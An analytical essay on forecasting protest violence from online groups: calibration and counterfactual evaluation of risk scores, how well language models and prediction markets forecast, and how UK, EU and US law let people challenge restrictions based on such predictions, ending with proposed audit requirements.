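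Poor calibration is often easy to repair when outcomes are known. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), language models estimated whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. One model, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223 (lower is better), worse than the 0.193 from always stating the base rate. Platt scaling, which uses resolved cases to fit a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, improved its score to 0.148. An operator that acts on its alarms lacks the resolved cases needed for this repair.

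### Which probability has to be right

The decision rule uses the no-action probability, but a model trained on an operator's records learns how often groups riot under the operator's existing practice. The two can differ enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the police act against most groups that post threats, and that their action prevents three-quarters of riots:

| | Groups that post threats | Other groups |
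| --- | --- | --- |
| Riot rate if left alone | 12% | 4% |
| Share the police act against | 90% | 0% |
| Riot rate in the records | 3.9% | 4% |

A model fitted to the last line would rate the threatening groups as slightly safer than the others. It would also pass an ordinary calibration check, because that check uses the same records.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, define calibration for the probability that matters. Among cases with scores in a narrow band, the share that would have had the bad outcome without intervention should match the scores. They estimate that probability from the cases that decision-makers left alone, which is valid under three assumptions:

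- Acting on one case does not affect the outcome of another.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision to act and the outcome without action.
- Every case had some chance of being left alone.

The cases left alone may still be unrepresentative, so Coston and colleagues check the model with a doubly robust estimate. It starts with the model's forecast for every case, then corrects it using the errors on the cases left alone, giving more weight to types of case that were rarely left alone. Suppose the model gives each of 100 similar groups a 10% chance of rioting if left alone, and the operator leaves 20 of them alone. The forecast implies two riots among those 20, but three occur. Each group left alone represents five groups, so the one extra riot counts as five, and the estimate for all 100 rises from 10 riots to 15. With enough data, the method gives the right answer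 as long as either the forecasts or the estimated chances of being left alone are right.

Coston and colleagues tested this on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and an investigation can change what happens to the child. The researchers trained one model on all the outcomes and a second only on calls that staff had not investigated. Both predicted whether somebody would report the case again within six months. On an ordinary check, the first model looked better and the second seemed to exaggerate the risk. On the doubly robust check, the second was well calibrated and the first underestimated the risk.

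That finding relies on the three assumptions, but other evidence supports it. If staff had used the first model to choose half of the calls for investigation, they would have investigated just over half of the cases in which a child was later removed from home. With the second model, they would have investigated 73% of them. These figures partly measure how well the models agree with staff, because staff decided on the removals.

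The assumptions are much harder to defend for movements. Groups share members, and some groups are so alarming that no operator would leave them alone. Officers may also leave a group alone for a reason they don't record, such as a reassuring phone call with its organiser. A model trained on groups left alone for such reasons will underestimate the danger from the others, and as Coston and colleagues acknowledge, no one can tell from the data whether this has happened.

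*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes asking for one forecast per action. No single forecast was right in the earlier suppression example, where acting cut the riot rate from 12% to 6%. A forecaster who says "12% if you don't act and 6% if you do" is right in both cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct conditional forecasts always exist when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

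They also prove that ordinary scoring rules, including the Brier score, do not generally reward forecasters for giving those correct forecasts. Suppose the police act only if the no-action forecast is above 20%. A forecaster who believes the true figure is 12% could say 25%. The police would then act, and only the forecast for action would be scored, because nobody would learn what would have happened otherwise. If the forecaster expects a rate of 6% with police action, this exaggeration improves their expected score, because an accurate forecast of 6% gets a better expected Brier score than an accurate forecast of 12%. Randomly leaving some groups alone reduces this incentive, because the no-action forecast is then sometimes tested.

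### Ten riots in 500 cases

Suppose an operator has left alone 500 groups that its system gave a 2% chance of rioting. If that rating is right, about ten should riot, and if the groups are also independent, the number will be between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time. A result in that range is therefore no reason for concern. But the result would also fall in that range 74% of the time if the true rate were only 1%, and about as often if it were 3%.

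An error of this size can reverse a decision. An operator that acts when the predicted probability is above 1.5% would act against all 500 groups, although it should leave them alone if the true rate is 1%. The operator would need about 1,300 groups that it had left alone to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%. A police force with 50 alarms a year would need 26 years to collect that many, even if it never acted on an alarm.

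A simulated world avoids the shortage of outcomes, because researchers can run it repeatedly from the same point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building game at 30 points and ran it forward 1,000 times from each. The share of runs in which an event happened gave its true probability. They gave 24 language models a written report of each city and asked for forecasts. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In a strategy game, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% for events with a true probability of about 2%.

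Some of this exaggeration comes from the study's design. Lee and colleagues selected questions with low true probabilities, and the models did not see the full game state, so even a calibrated forecaster would have guessed too high on many of them. Still, eight of the 24 models did worse on the city questions than a simple average from other cities. More capable models exaggerated less. Most ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the best models of late 2026 may do better with more reasoning. A police force that used weaker models without correction might see forecasts of 20% for groups with almost no chance of rioting.

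By contrast, the models underestimated size. When they forecast quantities in the strategy game 150 turns ahead, the result exceeded their 75th percentile in 56% of cases, when it should have done so in at most 25%. For historical American measles outbreaks forecast 20 weeks ahead, the result exceeded it in 82% of cases. If the same errors apply to movements, a model might exaggerate the chance that a small group riots but underestimate how large a successful march becomes.

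### Drift and proxy labels

Slogans, platforms and tactics can change before enough riots have occurred to check the probabilities. Suppose a system rates 500 groups, spread evenly over a year, and gives each a 2% chance of rioting, while the actual rate rises steadily from 1% in January to 3% in December. About ten groups riot over the year, so the rating looks perfectly calibrated, but by December it is a third too low. The last three months alone would include about 125 groups and three or four riots, too few to detect the change.

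An operator that upgrades its language model also can't assume that the old model's calibration record still applies. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly worse Brier score than the older Opus 4.1 on the same questions, by 0.009.

A system can also be calibrated to the wrong outcome. Suppose a platform gives each of 1,000 groups a 30% chance of breaking its rules, and moderators later decide that 300 of them did. The forecasts are calibrated, but if six of the 1,000 groups riot and only two of those are among the 300, the moderators' verdicts are almost no help in predicting violence. Collecting more verdicts would make the platform more confident in the 30% but would not help it estimate the probability of a riot.

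Coston and colleagues made a related choice. They used second reports as their outcome, although removal from home is more serious, because second reports could be observed whether or not staff investigated. Staff could order removal only after an investigation, so the records could not show how often it would have happened without one.

### How good are current forecasters?

Forecasts can be very well calibrated when questions resolve clearly and often. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million contracts on prediction markets, where people trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a probability. Events happened about as often as the prices implied, across four platforms and 12 subjects. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that estimates for some highly consequential subjects were consistently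 too high or too low.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, shows that an overall calibration result can hide large differences between subjects. On the exchange Kalshi, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in politics but 69% for weather. Political prices were too close to 50%. Le's correction for political contracts about a week from resolution turns 70 cents into roughly 83%, and the same formula turns 10 cents into about 2%. Le excluded prices below 5 cents, where tiny price changes have too much influence, so the results don't cover the range that matters most for new groups.

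AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still led by 0.017 on the Brier score. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Some of ForecastBench's questions use ACLED's conflict data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are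 old and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

A second contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a similar result. It compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead small enough that it could easily be chance.

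These contests measure overall accuracy, not calibration alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested calibration directly on Kalshi questions, and Li and colleagues summarise the result as systematic overconfidence. In Li and colleagues' own test, four Claude models answering from memory scored 0.183 to 0.192, while always stating the base rate would score about 0.216. Systems that can search for news should do better. The direction of error also varies by subject. The model in the geometry study was far too optimistic, while all the models in the cancer study were too pessimistic, with average forecasts of 66% to 71% when 75% of trials were completed. A correction learned on one subject could therefore worsen forecasts on another.

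These results probably don't apply very far to rare riots. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". A forecaster who is always two percentage points too high adds only 0.0004 to a Brier score, which would hardly affect a ranking. But for a group with a true probability of 2%, that error doubles the forecast. Contests also favour questions with undisputed answers, and Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 it asked that spring. A question about whether the incinerator group "rioted" after forty members broke a gate might have been cancelled too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that good results on such tests may not carry over to real forecasting, and that information from after the forecast date can leak into tests on past events.

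The no-action probability is also a conditional forecast, a type on which AI systems have performed worse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. In Lee and colleagues' strategy game, models that received a relevant new fact usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

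Even a good answer to a conditional question may be the wrong number to act on, because such questions can confuse cause with correlation, as Alexander explains. If an official asks how likely a riot is "if the police stay away", a sensible forecaster may give a low figure because police stay away from marches they expect to be calm. But the official wanted to know what would happen if the police stayed away from this particular march.

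### Partial remedies

**Shorter horizons** bring outcomes sooner and leave less time for conditions to change. On average, prices in Le's data were too close to 50% when the outcome was more than a month away and close to calibrated in the last hour. But shorter horizons also reduce the lead time and make the event less likely within each window. A 2% chance of a riot within 14 days is about 0.14% a day, so each forecast provides less information.

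Predictions of more common intermediate events, such as marches, are easier to check. Suppose 100 of 500 groups hold a march and ten of those marches become riots. The operator can estimate the chance of a march fairly precisely, at between about 17% and 24%. But the chance that a march becomes a riot could be anywhere from 6% to 17%, because there are still only ten riots. The operator has learned a lot about marches, most of which are lawful, but almost nothing more about violence.

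**Pooling across countries** provides more riots to test the forecasts against. Twenty countries with 500 cases each would produce about 200 riots if the 2% rating is right, enough to detect a true rate of 1%. But if half of the countries have a rate of 1% and the other half 3%, the pooled forecasts will look perfectly calibrated even though they are wrong in every country. Le warns against pooling different subjects for this reason. But Le also estimates that about half of the apparent variation in calibration between types of contract was noise, so treating every country as unique would also be a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to start with the pooled rate and adjust it for each country as evidence accumulates.

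**Scoring against other forecasters** makes results comparable across questions of different difficulty, but it usually still requires knowing what happened. In Metaculus's head-to-head score, a forecaster who says 4% against a rival's 2% gains 69 points if the event happens and loses about 2 if it doesn't. The gain from one riot outweighs the losses from more than 30 groups that stay quiet, so the result of a short contest depends mostly on luck.

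Some checks can be done without knowing what happened. A forecaster should not give a higher chance of a riot within seven days than within 14, or a higher chance of a violent march than of any march. Failing such a check proves that something is wrong, but passing is little evidence of calibration, because a forecaster who always states the same wrong base rate can be perfectly consistent. Agreement between models is not strong evidence either. Li and colleagues found that the average correlation between different models' errors was 0.62 on events after their training data ended, compared with 0.42 on earlier events. An operator that scored each model by its distance from the others' average would reward it for sharing their mistakes.

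**Reporting ranges** makes the uncertainty visible. If ten of 500 groups riot, the range for the true rate is about 1.1% to 3.6%. An operator who acts only above 4% has good grounds to leave such groups alone, while one who acts above 2% can see that the true rate could be on either side of that threshold. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small language model that takes another model's forecast and returns a distribution of plausible probabilities instead of one number. Ranges also need checking. In Lee and colleagues' strategy game, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

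**Abstaining** means giving no probability when there are too few comparable cases. The system can still rank groups for a person to read, because ranking requires discrimination but not calibration. The operator must decide in advance what an abstention means, because staff could otherwise treat "unknown" as "dangerous". If it means taking no restrictive action without specific evidence of violence, the system will help least with new slogans on new platforms, which early detection is supposed to catch.

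## Who can hold the operator to account, and with what evidence?

An operator can act on its scores even if nobody has shown that they are calibrated, so people it wrongly flags need a way to challenge it. They must know about the action and receive a reason for it, an independent body must be able to test that reason, and a finding against the operator must have a consequence.

In March 2003, British police stopped three coaches taking about 120 people to a protest against the Iraq war at an airbase in Gloucestershire. Officers suspected that some passengers planned violence, found masks and shields on board, and sent everyone back to London under escort. The passengers knew they had been stopped, so one of them, Jane Laporte, could sue, and the police had to explain their reasons in court. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the police because the officer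 in charge had not thought violence was imminent and had turned back people who had shown no sign of planning any. If a platform had instead demoted the protesters' online group, they might have noticed only that fewer people were replying.

### Britain: the platform decides

In June 2026 Ofcom decided how platforms should prepare for disorder like the riots after the Southport killings. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK. The threat must be highly likely to have come from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal posts (terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, and foreign interference) or posts harmful to children. Each platform writes a protocol listing the indicators it will watch, and deploys a response team when it decides a crisis is occurring "or is likely to occur",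 which allows it to intervene before a crisis begins.

The measures cover large services with a medium risk of such content and services of any size with a high risk. They came into force on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a tracker by the law firm Reed Smith. They are recommendations, so a platform may use another approach if it can show that the alternative is equally effective. But a platform that follows all the relevant measures counts as having met its legal duties, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*.

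Ofcom leaves the choice of indicators to the platforms. Its examples include information from the police, news reports and a rise in user complaints. One platform could treat a doubling of complaints as a sign of a likely crisis while another waited for a call from the police, and both would be following the code. Complaints are also easy to generate, so supporters of the incinerator could help set off an alarm by reporting the campaign's posts in bulk.

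Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared that the government could declare a crisis. Ofcom replied that neither it nor ministers can do so under these measures. A minister who sees a threat to public safety can have Ofcom order platforms to make a public statement about their response. Platforms should consider such an order when deciding whether there is a crisis, but it doesn't settle the question. *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* (Antoniou, 2026) describes this as an emphasis on preparedness rather than emergency intervention by the regulator. This approach prevents a government from imposing restrictions by declaring a crisis, but it also means that no public body has to defend the prediction.

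Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), platforms need not publish their protocols. Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that rules under the Act must be foreseeable for users as well as platforms, because platforms affect users' freedom of expression in carrying out their duties. If the indicators are secret, the incinerator campaign can't foresee what will raise an alarm. Publishing exact figures would help people evade them, but a platform could disclose what kinds of evidence it uses and what it may do in response.

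Users can complain if a platform removes their posts as illegal, and Ofcom counts its existing measures on complaints as safeguards for free expression. These measures only help people who notice that the platform has acted. The Online Safety Act provides for advance notice and reasons when the largest platforms act against recognised news publishers, but campaign groups have no equivalent right.

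Ofcom accepts that some platforms may put speed before accuracy in a crisis and remove lawful posts, including political and religious speech. It stresses that it doesn't recommend this, but concludes that "a higher risk of false positives is likely to be proportionate" because the danger may be very serious and crises are rare.

Serious danger is a good reason to tolerate more errors, because it justifies acting on less evidence. The rarity of crises is a weaker reason, because platforms also act when they only think a crisis is likely. Suppose there is one real crisis a year, and a platform's daily check wrongly signals a crisis on 2% of other days. The platform would declare about seven false crises a year. Ofcom expects a crisis response to end within 90 days, but four consecutive 90-day responses to false crises would cover almost the whole year.

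Ofcom has given more specific guidance on errors for a simpler technology, the matching of known intimate images. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom's September 2026 measures set expectations for managing false positives, periodically reviewing effectiveness and having people check detected content.

After a crisis, a platform should record its key decisions and assess whether its protocol still works. Ofcom suggests, but doesn't require, that this analysis also cover the accuracy of the systems used. The platform need not publish the analysis or send it to Ofcom, though Ofcom can ask for it. Cost is a poor reason to keep it private, since Ofcom estimates that a large platform would spend between £7,000 and £25,000 on the analysis, and publishing a redacted version would probably add little to that.

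Even this check may miss false alarms, the cases an auditor would most need to see. Under the draft amendments, the analysis is due when the crisis ends or 90 days after it began, whichever comes first. If a platform restricts posts because it considers a crisis likely and none occurs, it is unclear when the analysis is due, or whether it is due at all. Ofcom's explanation of its decision counts the 90 days from when the platform decided that a crisis was occurring or likely, so Ofcom probably expects an analysis in these cases too.

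The measures exclude false stories that are legal, because Ofcom's codes can cover only illegal content and content harmful to children. A platform following them would act on calls to attack a mosque, but would get no guidance about a user who sincerely repeats a false claim about a killer's name. The exclusion keeps the regulator from deciding what is true. The platform can still demote the false claim under its own rules, but it doesn't have to record that decision in a crisis analysis.

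Ofcom has also narrowed its plan to hold back recommendations of possibly illegal posts pending review, which it first set out in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025). The version described in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a ministerial statement of 16 November, applies only to children's feeds. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the change takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it, so it was not yet in force in early December. Under this measure, adults will still receive recommendations that a reviewer would have stopped, but platforms won't have to withhold lawful posts from them.

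Police surveillance is subject to other checks. John Catt, a British peace campaigner with no convictions, asked the police in 2010 for the data they held on him and found 66 entries in a database on "domestic extremism". In *Catt v United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the entries had violated his right to privacy, partly because no rule set a maximum period for keeping them. But Catt could ask for his data only because the entries concerned him as an individual. If police write an assessment of the incinerator campaign that identifies nobody, data protection law gives the campaign's members no right to see it.

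### The European Union: a reason for every restriction

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users much better information. When a platform removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, it must tell the user by the time the restriction starts. It must also state the facts and the rule it relied on, and disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding.

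In 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled that X had broken these rules. X's software had wrongly linked a post by Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, to child sexual exploitation, and X had made his account harder to find without properly telling him why. Mekić had to discover the restriction himself, so the Act had not ensured that he was notified, but it gave him a right he could enforce in court.

The Act works less well when a platform acts on what it expects a group to do. The platform must give reasons if it relies on the law or its own rules, such as a rule against groups "likely to contribute to offline harm", but it could cite that rule without revealing the group's score or the event it predicted. If the platform treats a forecast as one of hundreds of ordinary ranking signals, it may argue that it hasn't imposed a restriction. Users could then learn the main ranking factors from its published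 terms, but not whether those factors had reduced their own group's audience.

Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. The usefulness of these figures depends on how platforms calculate them. Suppose a platform demotes the 1,018 groups in the earlier example, of which 1,000 are harmless. If 50 of the harmless groups complain and 40 win, and the platform counts only successful complaints as errors, it would report an error rate of about 4%, even though 98% of the demoted groups were harmless.

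Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how their services could harm public security, free expression and public debate, so they have to consider both missed riots and wrongful suppression. They must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties, which is easier than checking whether a group it demoted would have rioted.

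The Act has its own crisis mechanism, which differs from Britain's in who makes the decision. The European Commission may, on the recommendation of a board of national regulators, require the largest platforms to respond when a crisis "has occurred", meaning that extraordinary circumstances have led to a serious threat to public security or health. The Commission must publish its decision, and the measures can last three months at first. Platforms choose the measures, so they might still suppress the wrong groups, but people can see who declared the crisis and why.

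Researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished data from these platforms to study such risks and the measures taken against them. For instance, they could ask how many posts reviewers read in each group, which would help separate a rise in rule-breaking from a rise in reviewers' attention. But the right covers only existing data, so researchers can't use it to require a holdout. Platforms can be fined for obstructing researchers, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give them access to public data.

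Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A system that scored each member of the incinerator group from their online habits could be illegal. A system that used the group's growth and announced dates to give the whole group one score would probably be legal because it doesn't assess any particular person, even though police could use that score to turn all 30,000 members away from a march.

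The ban reflects the principle that the state should not treat people as suspects without evidence of something they have done. Group forecasts raise the same concern, arguably more strongly, since a member can be restricted because of what other people posted. But groups differ from individuals in ways that favour regulating group forecasts rather than banning them. For example, a forecast that a march will be large can help police keep traffic away from it, with no consequences for any member.

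The AI Act also requires the police systems it lists as "high-risk" to keep automatic logs and come with information about their accuracy. These duties start later than the ban. The list includes tools that assess the past criminal behaviour of groups, but it doesn't clearly include tools that forecast what a group will do next.

### The United States: strong rights, little information

The US Constitution protects groups well against punishment for predicted violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that the state may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which concerned a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, it ruled that people are not liable merely for belonging to a group in which others were violent. Under that ruling, if forty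 members of the incinerator group smashed a gate, membership alone would not make the other 29,960 liable for the damage.

People who are only being watched have much less protection. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of the US Army's surveillance of civilian protest argued that it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue over this chilling effect without also showing a specific present harm or threat of harm. Members of a secretly scored group would rarely have such evidence. In Britain, people who suspect unlawful covert surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it took place, though the tribunal may have no power over officers who simply read public posts.

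A federal regulation known as Part 23 explicitly protects groups. It applies to intelligence databases that police forces share using certain federal funds. Police may record an organisation's political views or activities there only if those views or activities relate directly to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion that the organisation is involved in it. Courts have generally declined to express reasonable suspicion as a percentage, but a score with a precision of 1.8% seems a poor basis for it. The regulation may not cover a bulletin like the one in Philadelphia, which warned about opponents of data centres in general. The people described in that bulletin learned of it only because journalists revealed it, and freedom of information laws often let police withhold such records.

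Congress has required much more openness about wiretaps. The judge must normally ensure that the people named in the order are notified within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone this for good reason. The courts also publish annual statistics, including how many of the intercepted conversations were incriminating, which is a measure similar to precision. These reports show that a government can publish how often secret surveillance was useful without exposing each investigation.

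Constitutional limits on the state don't normally bind platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain individual decisions. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that a platform like Facebook exercises a right of free expression when it chooses and arranges posts under its own standards. An American law modelled on the EU's duty to give reasons would therefore have to avoid burdening that right too heavily.

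The ruling left open how far this protection extends to automated decisions. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what counts as hateful. A system that demotes groups because it predicts a riot raises a similar question, since its operators may be unable to say which message they disapproved of.

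The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that government officials may not coerce private companies, which would include platforms, to suppress speech on their behalf. The case concerned a New York official who allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun lobby. Coercion is hard to prove, however. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court ruled 6–3 that they could not sue, because they had not shown that the restrictions probably resulted from official pressure rather than the platforms' own judgement, or that they were likely to be restricted in the same way again. It did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

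A group that loses its audience after a police referral would face the same difficulty. To connect the demotion to the referral, it would need records that only the police and the platform have, showing when the police contacted the platform, what they said and what the platform had already planned to do.

### Who should have to prove what?

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that developers should bear the burden of evidence. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential systems to study in detail, including one that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They argue that such systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency used to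 justify them.

Most of their seven objections also apply to predictions about groups. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may miss what matters, the training data may not match the setting where the system is used, and social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Performance may differ between groups in ways that adjusting the algorithm can't fix. For example, a model trained on English posts may misread a minority's slogans.

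Their remaining objection is that giving people a fair chance to contest decisions uses up the savings from automation. In the platform example, two or three people could read every flagged group. If all 1,000 harmless groups appealed and each appeal took six hours, the platform would need about 40 more people. It could save that money by discouraging appeals, but doing so would hurt the groups it had wronged.

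Wang and colleagues also find that redesigning these systems does not easily remove the problems. This seriously challenges any operator that hopes to make a weak forecast acceptable by adding a reviewer or a fairness test. Their argument applies most strongly to decisions that restrict people because of the score. It is less persuasive against using a score to choose which public posts a reviewer reads first, because a mistake there harms the group much less and the reviewer can look for specific evidence before doing anything else.

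There is also a case for regulated early action, because states sometimes have a legal duty to intervene. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. A post naming a mosque and a time of attack could create such a duty, but a 2% score for a group with no identified victim almost certainly would not.

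Defenders of early action can add that banning algorithms wouldn't end prediction. Human judgement was behind the demotion of the laptop story and the British police advice that disruption would be minimal, and neither came with a probability that anyone could check. An automated system is easier to audit than a supervisor's hunch, but only if the operator writes down the threshold, keeps a log and shows both to somebody.

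The burden of proof matters more here than in most disputes because acting on a prediction may erase the evidence of whether it was right. Whoever has to prove what would have happened will nearly always lose, whether that is a demoted group trying to show that it would have stayed peaceful or the operator trying to show that the group would have rioted. A reasonable compromise is to judge single decisions on the evidence available at the time, and to make the operator prove that the programme as a whole does more good than harm, since only the operator can collect that proof.

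### What an auditor could demand

Existing laws contain parts of such a system, but none combines them for predictions about groups.

| Demand | Closest existing rule | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written target event | AI Act: developers of high-risk systems must state their intended purpose | A purpose such as "public safety" is not an outcome anyone can check |
| A threshold and expected false alarms, fixed beforehand | AI Act: accuracy information for high-risk systems; Digital Services Act: published error rates | The threshold at which this operator acts, and how many false alarms it expects |
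| A log of every alarm | AI Act: automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months; Ofcom: key decisions in a crisis | Group forecasts may not count as high-risk, and Ofcom's record can omit alarms that staff dismissed |
| An expiry date | Part 23: police intelligence records expire after five years unless revalidated; Digital Services Act: reasons must give a restriction's duration | A maximum length for demotions |
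| Delayed notice | US wiretap law: normally within 90 days of the order's end | Monitoring of public posts |
| Published results | Digital Services Act: moderation reports; US wiretap law: annual statistics | How many restricted groups would have done harm |

The target event has to be specific enough for two strangers to agree on whether it happened. For the incinerator group, it might be "within 14 days, police record at least three injuries at a gathering that the group announced". The operator should give the auditor this definition before scoring any cases, so that the operator can't change it afterwards.

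If the platform fixes the expected number of alarms in advance, the auditor can compare it with the actual number before any outcomes are known. If the platform predicted about 1,000 alarms a month and its system raises 3,000, the threshold, the input data or the groups have changed. The platform should have to explain which before it continues to act. It could still change the threshold in an emergency if it recorded the time and the reason.

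The log should include alarms that reviewers dismissed and a random sample of groups that the system never flagged, since an auditor can't estimate recall from alarms alone. It should also record police action against groups that a platform left alone. Six months is too short to keep the log, because a police force with 50 alarms a year would have only about 25 on file at any moment, far too few to test a forecast of rare violence.

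The forecast period can set the expiry date for a demotion. If the system predicts a riot within 14 days, that prediction can no longer justify a demotion on day 15, and the operator should lift it unless new evidence supports another. Without a time limit, the operator could use the lack of violence to justify restricting the group indefinitely. The demotion may be the only reason the group stayed quiet, as some operators will argue, but that would be equally possible after a year.

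Notice is the hardest demand to design. Telling organisers immediately lets them appeal before the council votes, but it may also warn people who are planning an attack. It makes sense to treat restrictions and surveillance differently. A platform that demotes a group should tell the group's administrators at once, as EU law already requires for many restrictions, because the loss of audience starts immediately. Police who only read a group's posts could wait until the predicted danger has passed, with an independent official approving any longer delay. Even then, learning that police had been reading the group's posts could frighten away some of its members. Keeping the surveillance secret would avoid that but leave members unable to challenge it.

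The operator should publish how many alarms it received, how it responded, how many people appealed and what share of any held-out groups turned violent, with an uncertainty range. Independent assessment also matters. FIPR (2026), a British research foundation on information policy, asked Ofcom to add an independent audit of whether safety measures are accurate, reliable and fair, instead of leaving assessment to the industry alone. An auditor would have trouble judging this if they could see only what the platform chose to record.

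Regulators could also require operators to produce evidence to keep their permission to restrict groups on the basis of a score. The permission might lapse after two years unless the operator had shown, through a holdout or one of its alternatives, that its actions prevented more harm than they caused. A large platform could run such a test on its own, but a small police force would have to pool its cases with other forces or limit itself to actions that don't need the permission, such as reading public posts and checking whether a threat is real.
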